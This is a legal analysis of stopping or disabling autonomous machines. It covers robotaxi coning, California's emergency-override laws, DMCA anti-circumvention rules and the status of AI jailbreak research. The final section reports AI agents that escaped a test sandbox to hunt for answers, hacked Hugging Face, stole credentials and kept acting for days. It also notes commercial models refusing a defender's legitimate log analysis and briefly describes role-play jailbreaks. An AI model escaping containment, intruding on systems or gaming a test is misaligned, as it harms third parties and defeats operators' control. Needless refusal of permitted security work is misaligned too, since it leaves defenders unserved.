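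Coning would be easier to prosecute under New York's tampering offence, which requires an intent to cause substantial inconvenience, because that is more or less the purpose of coning. But an operator suing for trespass to chattels would struggle to recover much anywhere, because a robotaxi that stands idle for ten minutes loses perhaps one fare.

Endangering people changes the legal analysis more than damaging the car does. If a protester steps in front of a robotaxi on a fast road and the car brakes hard, the driver behind may hit it and a passenger could be hurt, even though the protester did no direct damage to the car. A prosecutor could then consider charges for endangering people, including under section 33 if the robotaxi counts as operating in interstate commerce, which is doubtful for a taxi that never leaves one city.

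A legislature could settle the question by creating a specific offence of interfering with autonomous vehicles. A 2016 Michigan bill proposed up to life in prison for hacking a car's electronic systems, but it would not have covered stopping a car with a traffic cone. California's two main laws on robotaxis and emergencies regulate the companies and create no new offence for members of the public. The offence would need careful drafting, because a broad ban on making a driverless car stop would cover a pedestrian who holds up a hand to keep one from hitting a dog.

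### Britain's unadopted interference offence

In Britain, section 25 of the Road Traffic Act 1988 makes it an offence to get on to a motor vehicle on a road, or to tamper with its brake or another part of its mechanism, "without lawful authority or reasonable cause". Someone who reaches into a robotaxi to stop it from rolling over a child has reasonable cause and so commits no offence. In California, the same person might have to rely on a general defence such as necessity.

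Section 22A of the same Act contains a more serious offence, intentionally interfering with a vehicle when any reasonable person would see that doing so is dangerous. It carries up to seven years in prison but does not apply in Scotland. Neither section fits very well when a protester puts a cone on a stationary robotaxi in a quiet street, because the protester touches no mechanism and the danger is not obvious. Wilful obstruction of the highway is a more likely charge.

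Coning is probably not criminal damage in English law, although the courts define damage more broadly than everyday usage does. In *Morphitis v Salmon* (1990) the High Court accepted that damage can include a temporary loss of usefulness, which arguably covers coning. But in *Drake v DPP* (1994) the court held that a wheel clamp had not damaged the car it immobilised, because nothing had intruded on the integrity of the car itself. Coning a car is much more like clamping it than slashing its tyres.

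In 2022 the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, the official law reform bodies, published a joint report on automated vehicles. They recommended clarifying that the tampering offence covers an automated vehicle's software as well as all its physical parts. They also proposed an aggravated offence for people whose wrongful interference with a vehicle causes death or serious injury.

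Neither proposal appears in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. The Act's aggravated offence applies instead to companies that withhold safety information or give false safety information, where death or serious injury results. The Act also gives the police powers to stop and seize automated vehicles. The omission of the two proposals probably matters little when somebody dies, since prosecutors can still charge manslaughter, but it matters more for minor interference. A person who tapes over a robotaxi's camera may argue that the camera is not part of the car's "mechanism", and a court would have to decide whether it is.

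### California's official route since July 2026

California's Assembly Bill 1777 gives officials direct access to the people who supervise driverless cars, so a firefighter who needs a robotaxi moved does not have to disable it with a traffic cone or find a legal defence for doing so. The bill became law in September 2024 and took effect on 1 July 2026. It applies to companies whose vehicles run with nobody inside to take over. CalMatters' *AB 1777* (2024) summarises the main duties it imposes, and the DMV wrote them into its permit rules, the *Order to Adopt*.

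Each company must staff an emergency telephone line whenever its cars are on public roads, and a person who knows where the cars are must answer within 30 seconds. Each car must also have a two-way voice device that lets an official beside it reach such a person within 30 seconds. That person must be able to immobilise the car, let the official move it, or make it move as the official directs. The rules on voice devices and overrides do not apply to most heavy lorries.

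An override is a built-in control that lets someone other than the operator take over a car. AB 1777 does not require companies to install one, but if a car already has an override that lets a person at the scene move it, the company must give police and firefighters access to it in an emergency and train them to use it. According to the Assembly Committee on Transportation, Waymo's cars have an override, while Zoox, an Amazon company, builds robotaxis without a steering wheel.

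Officials can also clear an area by sending the company an "emergency geofencing message", which specifies the area and how long cars must stay away. The company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area, but the regulation sets no deadline for the cars to finish leaving. The DMV's announcement, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), describes the requirement more broadly, as an obligation on cars inside the zone to exit. According to the DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, commenters objected that an earlier draft went further than AB 1777, and the DMV changed its definition to match the statute.

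When a robotaxi commits an ordinary traffic offence, a police officer can stop it and issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance". The officer leaves the notice with the car's registration papers, and the company must send it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it for priority review because the car seemed dangerous. The notice itself carries no fine. Koopman, an engineer who studies autonomous vehicle safety, told ABC7 News, in *Driverless cars can now get citations*, that a fine of several hundred dollars would mean little to a big company and that what happens after the notice is more important.

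Afterwards, the DMV may reduce the size of a company's fleet in a given area, restrict its routes or hours, or require a human test driver in each car. If it finds an imminent hazard, it can act at once. The company may then ask for a hearing, which the DMV must hold within 21 days, but the restriction stays in force in the meantime. Before these rules, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit, which was too severe to be of much use against a company whose cars merely kept blocking bus lanes.

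### How SB 1246 lost its deadlines

A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 tested the older arrangements. Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more, according to the Assembly Committee on Transportation. Dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one dispatcher was on hold for 53 minutes. The mayor eventually called Waymo's chief executive.

Senator Dave Cortese responded with Senate Bill 1246. It would have given emergency officials, tow operators and the companies' "local incident technicians" a manual override in every commercial driverless vehicle. It would also have set deadlines for clearing a blocked lane, crossing or fire hydrant: five minutes after the company detected the obstruction if the car could still drive, and 30 minutes if it needed towing or a technician. Legislators removed the deadlines and most of the override requirement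 before Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 30 September 2026. The law takes effect on 1 July 2028.

| | March 2026 version | May 2026 version | Law as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override | Emergency steering wheel in every car | Controls in every car to disable it, put it in neutral and turn it off | Remote control by company staff allowed instead |
| Removing a blocking car | 5 or 30 minutes | 5 or 30 minutes | No deadline |
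| Technician | On the scene within 10 minutes | Maximum time for the DMV to set | Immediate dispatch, with DMV guidelines on arrival times |
| Penalty for blocking an emergency | $10,000 | $10,000 | Up to $10,000, after 30 minutes |

The enacted override section covers commercial vehicles without manual controls such as a steering wheel. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026), remote staff must be able to move the vehicle as an official directs, turn it off and keep it still, or put it in neutral so that the official can push it. If that fails, the company must immediately send a technician or tow operator. The DMV cannot allow a company to deploy a vehicle that does not comply, and this is a stronger sanction than any of the fines.

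The 30-minute period begins only when an official asks for a technician, as San Francisco's transport authority notes in *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). If a fire captain spends 20 minutes on other methods before asking, those minutes don't count. Moon (2026), in *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*, reported penalties for cars that block emergency crews for longer than 30 minutes, which could mislead readers about when the period starts. Once the period has passed, a city or county lawyer must sue to obtain a penalty, and the judge may consider causes beyond the company's control. Failing to dispatch a technician, or to warn local authorities of a fleetwide breakdown, can cost up to $5,000 per violation, but neither these failures nor exceeding the 30 minutes is a crime.

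The Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association asked legislators to wait to see how the July 2026 rules worked. Opponents also called the ten-minute deadline for technicians impossible, pointing to stretches of highway with more than 60 miles between exits and to an average commute of nearly 32 minutes in Los Angeles (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2026). The Assembly Committee on Transportation largely agreed and thought a fixed time limit for arriving in person would set companies up to fail.

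That argument is convincing for technicians stuck in traffic, but much less so for a car that can still drive. Whether such a car moves within five minutes depends mainly on how many remote staff the company employs. Waymo had about 70 on duty for a fleet of 3,000, or one for every 43 cars. The Assembly committee cited research by Bogg and Birrell, who found that one person can best supervise five to seven automated vehicles. The comparison is imperfect because Waymo's staff advise cars that run into difficulty and do not watch each one continuously, but one person for 43 cars is still few when hundreds of cars need help at once. Earlier versions of the bill set minimum staffing ratios. The final law lets companies plan their own capacity, which must cover the maximum number of simultaneous remote sessions they identify.

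Federal law gave legislators another reason for caution. The federal government normally sets design standards for cars, so a state that requires a particular steering wheel or switch risks having a court strike the requirement down. A bill then before Congress, the SELF DRIVE Act, would expressly allow some vehicles without manual controls. The Senate Judiciary Committee thought the concern was speculative and saw no conflict with federal law yet, but the Assembly Committee on Transportation was more worried.

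The California Professional Firefighters, the California Police Chiefs Association and the California Association of Highway Patrolmen all supported the bill. Senator Dave Cortese's office argued in *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles* that crews need "a direct line to someone who can act, not a corporate voicemail". It described a driverless car that became stranded near a grass fire outside Redwood City in August 2025. A highway patrol officer needed about 30 minutes to get into the car and move it.

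That incident supports both a simple override and regular training in its use. It also shows the main weakness of the compromise, which is that remote control depends on a working connection. The final law excuses slow responses by remote staff when a wider telecommunications failure cuts the cars off. A long power cut can bring down mobile phone masts as well as traffic lights, so officials who rely on remote staff may be unable to move a car when they most need to, while a lever in the car would still work.

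### A stalled robotaxi in front of a fire engine

Suppose that in December 2026 an empty robotaxi stalls across a narrow San Francisco street, and a fire engine cannot get past it to a burning flat at the far end. The crew needs the car to move, whereas most people who want to disable a machine want it to stop.

**A passer-by** can call 911 and read out the number on the car. The company's 30-second line is for officials, so a call from a member of the public may take much longer. Climbing in and releasing the brake is legally risky, because section 10853 of the Vehicle Code forbids manipulating the brakes of an unattended vehicle or setting it in motion. Necessity would be a strong defence if someone were trapped in the flat and nobody else were there. It is a weak defence when a fire crew is on the scene, since the crew has lawful ways to move the car. A passer-by is in a much better legal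 position if they help to push because a firefighter asks.

**A firefighter** should normally begin by using the voice device or the emergency line to tell the remote operator where the car must go. If the car has an override, the firefighter may use it. A geofencing message will keep the company's other cars away if the department has set up the system with the company. If none of this works in time, the crew can force the car aside. An old San Francisco case, *Surocco v. Geary* (1853), provides a precedent for a more drastic step. The California Supreme Court held that the city's chief magistrate owed nothing for blowing up a house to stop a fire from spreading. In January 2023, San Francisco firefighters broke the front window of a Cruise car to stop it from driving over their hoses.

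**A police officer** can use the same line, voice device and override. The officer can also have the car towed, since section 22651 of the Vehicle Code lets police remove a vehicle that obstructs traffic or creates a hazard. If the car broke a traffic rule, the officer can issue a notice of noncompliance, which will not help the people in the flat but gives the DMV a record to use against the company later.

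**The remote operator** can move the car without permission and before anyone calls. Once an official calls, somebody must answer within 30 seconds and be able to release the car or move it as directed, but the law sets no deadline for clearing the car out of the way. Some remote staff cannot steer the car. Waymo has told Congress that its assistants do not directly drive its cars, so a car that does not respond to their advice may need someone at the scene.

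From July 2028 the fire captain will also be able to demand a technician. The captain should do so in the first call, because the request starts the 30-minute period. A fire can destroy a flat in much less time, so the crew will probably have pushed the car aside or carried its hoses past it long before the company risks a $10,000 penalty.

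## Breaking the digital locks on a machine one owns

An owner can unplug a household robot without asking anyone. It is harder to turn off only its autonomous functions, so that it still vacuums on command but no longer roams the house by itself. That usually requires changing the software, which the manufacturer may have locked. Bypassing the lock can violate section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, the American anti-circumvention law. Congress passed the section out of concern about digital piracy, but it applies to robots and tractors because copyright protects the programs that run them.

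### One ban on the act, another on the tools

The first ban forbids anyone to "circumvent a technological measure that effectively controls access to" a copyrighted work. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) gives the statutory definitions. Circumventing a measure means avoiding, bypassing, removing, deactivating or impairing it, including by decryption, without the copyright owner's authority. A measure effectively controls access if people ordinarily need to apply some information, process or treatment, with the copyright owner's authority, to access the work. A password on a robot's service menu meets that definition, but a warning sticker on its battery cover does not.

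The second ban is on making, importing, selling or otherwise supplying a product or service designed mainly to get past access controls. It also covers products and services that have little other commercial use, or that the seller markets for this purpose. A parallel provision covers tools that defeat copy protection.

The penalties depend largely on whether money is involved. A copyright owner or anyone else injured by the breach can sue for an injunction and for either actual losses or statutory damages of $200 to $2,500 per act or tool. The breach is a crime only if the person acts wilfully and for commercial advantage or private financial gain. The maximum for a first offence is five years in prison and a $500,000 fine, and both figures double for later offences. The risk of prosecution is therefore small for someone who unlocks her own robot for her own use but considerable for a business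 that sells unlocking kits.

Courts disagree about whether the section applies when nobody infringes a copyright. In *Chamberlain Group v. Skylink Technologies* (2004), a maker of garage-door openers sued a company that sold a compatible remote control. The Federal Circuit rejected the claim because opening one's own garage door has no reasonable relationship to infringement. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, declined to follow that reasoning in *MDY Industries v. Blizzard* (2010). An owner who only wants to stop a robot from roaming would have a good defence under *Chamberlain* but a much weaker one under *MDY*.

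### Permanent exceptions and three-year exemptions

Section 1201 has permanent exceptions for nonprofit libraries and schools, law enforcement and other government work, reverse engineering, encryption research, security testing, and protecting minors and personal information. The exception for personal information comes closest to a right to switch something off. If a program collects personal information about a user's online activities without clear notice or any way to prevent it, the user may bypass the lock to disable the collection, as long as the bypass has no other effect on access. Congress wrote no similar exception for disabling a machine that moves or makes decisions against its owner's wishes.

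Every three years the Librarian of Congress can also grant temporary exemptions. The Librarian acts on the recommendation of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office and must consult the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency in the Department of Commerce. Supporters of an exemption have to show that it concerns copyrighted works and that the use they want is probably not infringing. They must also show that the ban on circumvention is causing harm beyond mere inconvenience, or is likely to within three years. The first round, in 2000, produced two exemptions, and the 2024 round produced more than two dozen.

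A temporary exemption allows people to bypass a lock but not to supply a tool for doing it. The U.S. Copyright Office explains that the Librarian cannot make exceptions to the ban on tools, although some of the permanent exceptions do cover them. A farmer may therefore be free to bypass the lock on a tractor while the company that sells her the necessary program breaks the law. It is unclear whether she may write the program herself, because the ban lists "manufacture". She probably may, since the list ends with "or otherwise traffic in", which suggests supplying other people. But few farmers can write such a program, so the exemption is most useful to those who can.

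### The 2024 petition on AI research

In the ninth rulemaking, Jonathan Weiss asked for an exemption from section 1201 that would let researchers get past access controls on generative AI models to study bias. The Hacking Policy Council, the security company HackerOne, OpenPolicy and a group of academics supported him and asked for the exemption to cover "trustworthiness" research more broadly, including work on discrimination, copyright infringement, toxic output and other problems that are not strictly about security. An exemption for security research already existed, but they feared that it would not protect someone who tested whether a chatbot discriminates by race. The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner wrote to stress the value of research into AI safety and trustworthiness.

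The opponents were the app developers' association ACT, the bodies that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs, and a coalition called Joint Creators II. They argued that the exemption could cover almost any computer, including a Blu-ray player with an AI component, and that its supporters had not identified which locks they needed to break. In their view, the real obstacle was the companies' terms of service, which the Librarian cannot waive. They also argued that an exemption would be premature because Congress and the agencies were still working out how to regulate AI.

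Shira Perlmutter, then the Register, rejected the petition, though she called the research socially important. She narrowed the proposal to generative AI systems that companies run on their own servers, because supporters had described real difficulties only with those. Researchers could already download open models such as Meta's Llama 2 and test them without risking an account. She thought the research was probably fair use, a copyright exception for purposes such as criticism and scholarship, but she concluded that section 1201 was not what hindered the researchers.

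The evidence supports Perlmutter on that point. One team testing jailbreak prompts, which are written to get a model to produce something it would normally refuse to, left Baidu's chatbot Ernie out of its main study partly because Baidu kept suspending the team's accounts. Midjourney, which runs an image generator, repeatedly banned a researcher documenting apparent copies of copyrighted images and kept his subscription fees. He opened new accounts and finished the work. Neither case involved a threat to sue under section 1201, and an exemption would not have obliged either company to restore an account. Perlmutter also feared that an unnecessary exemption would imply that research outside its terms was illegal when it probably was not. The Librarian adopted her recommendations on 28 October 2024, according to the Federal Register (2024).

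### Research techniques outside section 1201

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* called the reasoning behind the refusal "actually good news", because Perlmutter had examined the usual research techniques and found that they did not appear to breach the section.

A researcher who opens a new account after a ban, or uses a valid login in a way the terms of service forbid, does not circumvent the login system. Most federal district courts that have considered the point agree that using genuine credentials is not circumvention, even without permission. Breaking into the login system through a backdoor would be circumvention.

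Some companies also limit how many requests a user can send in a given time. Perlmutter thought that a researcher who spaces out requests to stay within the limit is closer to obeying it than to breaking it. Switching between internet addresses did not seem to her to be circumvention either, though she had little evidence on the question.

Perlmutter then considered the safeguards that stop a model from giving harmful answers. These include filters on prompts and answers, hidden instructions and the model's own safety training. A jailbreak prompt tries to get around them, for example by putting a question about malware inside a role-play. She found no sign that the system processes such a prompt differently from any other. Because ordinary prompts pass through the same safeguards, she concluded that they do not control access to a copyrighted work. She took a similar view of fine-tuning,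 in which a user trains a model further on new examples. Even harmless fine-tuning can accidentally weaken safety training, so safety training is unlikely to count as an effective lock.

Under this reasoning, a person who talks a delivery robot into halting with a cleverly worded instruction has probably not circumvented anything under section 1201, although the tampering offences may still apply. An owner who persuades a household robot to stay in its dock is at even less legal risk. But Perlmutter's conclusions do not bind a court, and she stressed that she was not approving the conduct. A company can still close a researcher's account or sue for breach of contract.

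NTIA agreed with her about accounts and rate limits but still supported an exemption. It proposed a version of the security research exemption that didn't require researchers to acquire the device lawfully or get the operator's permission, because most of the research in question was unauthorised. It accepted that all but one of the techniques probably fell outside section 1201, so the remaining disagreement must have been about getting past safeguards.

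Perlmutter had the stronger legal argument, because supporters had to prove that section 1201 was causing the harm and could not name a researcher it had stopped. But a university lawyer deciding whether to approve a project would find a written exemption more reassuring than the Register's reading of the statute.

### The exemptions closest to an off switch

No existing exemption is specifically for turning off AI, but the U.S. Copyright Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* lists several that an owner might use instead. Small differences in their wording matter a great deal. Owners of cars, boats and farm vehicles may bypass locks for "diagnosis, repair, or modification", while owners of consumer devices may do so for "diagnosis, maintenance, or repair", which leaves out modification.

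The exemption for consumer devices covers repair but not modification. The regulation defines repair as restoring a device to its original specifications, or to later specifications authorised for it. Fixing a robot that ignores its boundary settings and wanders into the nursery is therefore a repair, but if the manufacturer designed the robot to wander, stopping it is a modification.

The vehicle exemption applies only if the owner acquired the vehicle lawfully and the modification itself is lawful. It excludes programs that the owner accesses through a separate subscription, and it does not excuse a breach of vehicle safety or emissions rules.

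The rules are more generous for phones and voice assistants, whose owners may bypass locks to remove software as well as to install it. Someone could rely on this to delete an unwanted AI assistant from a phone. A robot vacuum is a poor fit for the voice assistant category, even if it takes spoken commands, because the regulation describes a device designed to run a wide variety of programs and meant for installation in a home or office.

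The security research exemption covers any kind of computer program and allows people to look for security flaws and correct them. The researcher must have acquired the device lawfully or have permission from the computer's owner or operator, must work in a setting designed to avoid harm, and must use the findings mainly to make such devices or their users safer. A researcher who finds that strangers can take control of a robot through its autonomous navigation could disable that feature while testing a fix, but an owner who disables it only because the robot is annoying is not doing security research.

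The U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemptions to prohibition against circumvention* limits all these exemptions to noninfringing uses. An owner who turned off a robot's navigation and then shared copies of the manufacturer's whole program would need a separate defence to copyright infringement.

### The next round of exemptions

The current exemptions last until October 2027, and the U.S. Copyright Office has begun deciding what will replace them. Its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) reports that the Office reviewed 43 renewal petitions and grouped the contested and new proposals into ten classes. Supporters must file their evidence by 7 December 2026 and opponents by 22 February 2027, with replies due on 22 March. The new exemptions would run until October 2030.

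*The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One* (Gayed, 2026) describes a proposed class that would let owners unlock smart televisions to remove automatic content recognition, software that identifies what people are watching. This closely resembles the case of the unwanted robot function. If the Librarian grants the exemption, supporters of a similar one for household robots will have a useful precedent, although they would still need their own evidence.

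The Register plans to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which will have to go through the full process again. Device makers had challenged that exemption in court, and in September 2026 the D.C. Circuit upheld the Library of Congress's conclusion that such repair is likely fair use (Mealey's, *D.C. Circuit Affirms Medical Device Repair Exemption For DMCA* (2026)). Less than two months later, the Copyright Office found that new evidence from the makers had cast doubt on the existing record. The makers argued that the software for servicing a device and the software that runs it are different works with different locks. Gayed reports that the repair company Trimedx described having to choose between the manufacturer's expensive service and leaving a device out of use. Even an exemption that survives in court can lapse if its supporters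 fail to defend it every three years.

### Turning off a robot's or a tractor's autonomy

Suppose one person owns a household robot that patrols the house at night, and another owns a tractor that can plough a field without a driver. Each wants to keep the machine but switch off its autonomy, and neither manufacturer provides a setting for this. The table shows how section 1201 applies to four things they could do.

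| Action | Household robot | Tractor |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting the power | Lawful | Lawful |
| Removing a camera or receiver | Lawful, unless the owner must then bypass a lock | Lawful, and the exemption may cover bypassing a lock |
| Altering locked firmware | Probably a breach, unless it is a repair | Usually exempt |
| Publishing a working unlocking program | Probably a breach | Probably a breach |

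Cutting the power is lawful because it gives the owner no access to the software. Although it literally "deactivates" the lock, treating that as a violation would also make it illegal to switch off a locked phone. But without power, the robot stops cleaning as well as patrolling, and the farmer cannot use the tractor.

Removing a part is often the best option. A tractor without its satellite receiver may be unable to steer itself but still respond to the wheel. Section 1201 does not protect a receiver or a camera as such. But some manufacturers pair parts with software, so the machine will not start if a part is missing. The farmer could then rely on the vehicle exemption to bypass the lock, since she is modifying how the tractor works. The robot's owner has no such exemption, because removing a working camera is not a repair. Removing a security chip to get at the software would itself be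 circumvention.

Altering the firmware, the software built into the machine, is the most precise method because it can disable autonomy and leave everything else running. The farmer may do this if the software is on the tractor and the change breaks no safety rule. If she pays for autonomy through a separate subscription, the exemption doesn't cover that program, but she may be able to cancel the subscription instead. The robot's owner would have to rely on the Chamberlain decision or find a way in that doesn't count as circumvention. Using a repair technician's genuine password might qualify, given how most district courts treat valid credentials, but it could breach a contract.

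Publishing the method is safest when the method involves no lock. Anyone may write that unplugging the blue cable behind the left panel stops the robot from patrolling. Posting a program that unlocks the firmware is much riskier, even for the farmer, who may lawfully use it on her own tractor. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit upheld an order barring a hacker magazine from posting a DVD decryption program or knowingly linking to it. The court agreed with the magazine that computer code is speech but held that Congress could still regulate what the code does. A written explanation of the flaw in the lock falls somewhere between the cable instructions and the unlocking program in risk, and is safer the less it can be used directly as a tool.

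British law would be more lenient toward the robot's owner. For ordinary computer programs, section 296 of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 applies to people who supply the means to circumvent a lock or publish information to help others do so. They are liable only if they know, or have reason to believe, that someone will use it to make infringing copies. The section does not cover an owner who unlocks her own robot to keep it in its dock, and it probably does not cover a website that explains how she did it.

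### When stopping a machine requires breaking a lock

Section 1201 is only a slight obstacle to stopping a machine completely, but it becomes a serious one when the machine can be stopped only through its software. A manufacturer could seal a robot's battery inside the case and let the software override the off button. The owner could still smash the robot, but bypassing the lock to make the button work might breach section 1201. The law would then discourage the less destructive method, as the ban on jamming does with drones.

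The section hinders inspecting and modifying machines more than stopping them, but it can affect stopping them too. An owner who cannot read a robot's software may not know whether switching it off stops it completely or leaves it listening and able to wake itself. The security research exemption lets a specialist find out and publish the answer, but not sell owners a program that makes the robot shut down completely, so they may have to wait for the manufacturer to provide one.

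None of this gives an owner control over software that runs elsewhere. If the robot gets its instructions from an AI model on the manufacturer's servers, unplugging the robot leaves the model running for every other customer. Breaking into those servers to stop the model would be unauthorised access to someone else's computer, regardless of what the Librarian of Congress exempts.

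## Stopping an AI agent that attacks one's computers

In July 2026 AI agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a program in which an AI model works through a task over many steps, running commands and reading the results. These agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing how well its models could hack. Hugging Face shut the agents out of its own systems, but only OpenAI could turn them off, and for a week after the break-in neither company knew whose they were. The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, allowed Hugging Face to defend its own network but would probably have made it a crime to disable the agents on the outside computers that ran them.

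### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI had given the agents a test that required them to find and exploit flaws in software. It had turned off some of their usual safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. The agents were supposed to stay in an isolated environment, but they got out, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and went looking for them. OpenAI's technical report attributes most of the activity to an unreleased research model and some of it to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to customers that month.

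Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported more than 17,000 recorded events. In *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, the security expert Schneier (2026) quotes a later company timeline of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Most of these actions failed, according to Forlini (2026) in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. The agents still stole credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. The only customer content they opened was five datasets that seemed connected with the test.

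| July 2026 | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 | Agents compromise its production systems; the last recorded action is on 13 July | Unaware |
| 16 | Discloses the intrusion without knowing who was behind it | Unaware |
| 17 | Hears from OpenAI | Asks, as a customer, whether the intrusion affected its data |
| 19 | | Receives an alert about its own systems and investigates |
| 20 | Learns that the agents were probably OpenAI's | Connects the two incidents and stops the test |
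| 21 | | Announces that its models were responsible |

The companies connected the agents to the intrusion almost by accident. OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that Hugging Face replied it had already done so, because the intruder had used them.

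By then Hugging Face had done nearly everything a victim can do on its own systems. It had closed the flaws the agents used, removed their foothold, rebuilt the affected machines and revoked the stolen credentials. It had also reported the intrusion to law enforcement. OpenAI acknowledged that Hugging Face had detected and stopped the activity before the two teams were in touch. Hugging Face met a technical obstacle when it tried to analyse the logs with AI models. The commercial models it tried first refused much of the work because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. It used a Chinese open-weight model instead, which it could run on its own machines.

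None of this stopped the agents from acting elsewhere. On 19 July, six days after the last recorded action at Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents were still breaking further into OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI had every legal right to turn off its own agents, but finding them all took nine days. It stopped the test on 20 July and reported the family of research models shut down by 23 July, then found one more version running and shut it down on 29 July.

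### What the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids

The Act, section 1030 of title 18, protects practically every computer connected to the internet. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) sets out its main offences. One is intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and obtaining information from it. Another is recklessly causing damage through such access. A third is knowingly sending a program or command and thereby intentionally causing damage.

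Authorisation normally comes from whoever owns or runs the computer. In 2021 the Supreme Court narrowed the Act by holding that someone with a genuine account does not commit a crime merely by using it for an improper purpose. In *Cyber Offense*, Raghavan, Engelking and Tang (2026) doubt that the ruling helps defenders who enter an attacker's systems, since they have no permission to be there.

The Act defines "damage" more broadly than everyday speech does, as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. Someone who stops a program on another company's server makes it unavailable, and so causes damage even if the company can restart it a minute later. Pausing an AI agent on its operator's server could therefore be a federal crime, even though a stranger who pauses a delivery robot may owe nothing in tort.

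Anyone who suffers damage or loss from a violation can also sue, usually if the losses reach $5,000 within a year, including the cost of responding to the intrusion. If a well-meaning defender knocks out a bystander's server, the bystander could sue the defender under the same provision.

The Act has no exception for self-defence, and Volokh and Kerr disagreed about whether courts could read one in. Section 1030(f) exempts lawfully authorised investigative, protective or intelligence activity by American law enforcement agencies and by federal intelligence agencies. The FBI could therefore have entered the agents' base with the proper legal authority. This exemption does not cover a private company such as Hugging Face, which could report the crime and wait for the authorities to act.

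### Did OpenAI break the law?

Prosecution is one of the few threats in American law that might push a company to contain its agents and stop them quickly. According to *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026), the law professor Paul Ohm suggested to a Senate hearing that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published accounts of the incident would make them read like an indictment that included the defendant's confession.

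But an employee can form criminal intent, and the law does not recognise such intent in software. *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* (Sokhansanj, 2026) describes hacking law as assuming that a human intended the break-in. Justice Department policy requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time of the access, the facts that made it unauthorised. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI learned of the breach a week after it happened. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the cybersecurity unit in the department's computer crime section, told Johnson that he would not rely on the Act as it stands.

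A Ninth Circuit ruling from the same summer makes it harder to treat the agent as the offender. Amazon had sued the AI company Perplexity over an agent that shops for its users. According to Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026), the court held that a person, not the agent, does the "accessing" under the Act. Perplexity's users had sent their agent to Amazon, whereas nobody at OpenAI had sent an agent to Hugging Face.

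Cohen and her co-authors think recklessness offers a way round this, because running a highly capable model on a hacking task, with its safeguards off and some connection to the outside world, could amount to disregarding a known risk. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the signals that OpenAI missed, which could support this theory. On 27 June OpenAI's staff traced suspicious activity to this kind of test and advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July they found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal service. They took the service offline, changed some of the protections, and resumed the tests two days later.

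The weakness is in the clause itself, which covers reckless damage only if the person first "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation. Both precedents that Cohen and her co-authors cite involved intentional access. Robert Morris was convicted over a 1988 program that spread much further than he expected, but he had written it to get into other people's computers. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), the carmaker had deliberately sent a software update to its customers' cars. Schneier asked how the OpenAI case differs from Morris's, which was also an experiment that went further than intended. The difference is that OpenAI meant its agents to attack only the test.

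Former prosecutors disagree about how much this matters. *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026) quotes one, Michael Zweiback, who believes the Justice Department has statutes it could use against reckless testing. Kiran Raj, a former senior official there, called it "a pretty big stretch" to treat the companies as intending the hacks. By late September the FBI had announced no investigation, and its director had told Congress that the bureau should concentrate on people who build models to commit crimes. A June 2026 executive order tells the Attorney General to prioritise cases against people who use AI to hack, but it does not change the Act's intent requirements.

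As more companies disclose such incidents, it becomes harder for any of them to claim surprise. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three similar cases. Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its Claude models entered the real systems of three organisations. It had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with the contractor that ran the test environment. One model carried on after recognising that its target was real, while the newest one stopped. Meta and Google have made similar disclosures. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who advises on AI governance, told Johnson that only the first company could plausibly say it did not know its agents might do this.

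Kajunju makes a good argument about negligence but a weaker one about the Act, because someone can know that an agent might escape without intending it to enter anybody's computer. Civil claims on other grounds avoid this problem, and California has sued over the incident. Section 3 of Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 has a similar gap. It covers people who recklessly impair a computer, but only if they know that what they are doing to it is unauthorised.

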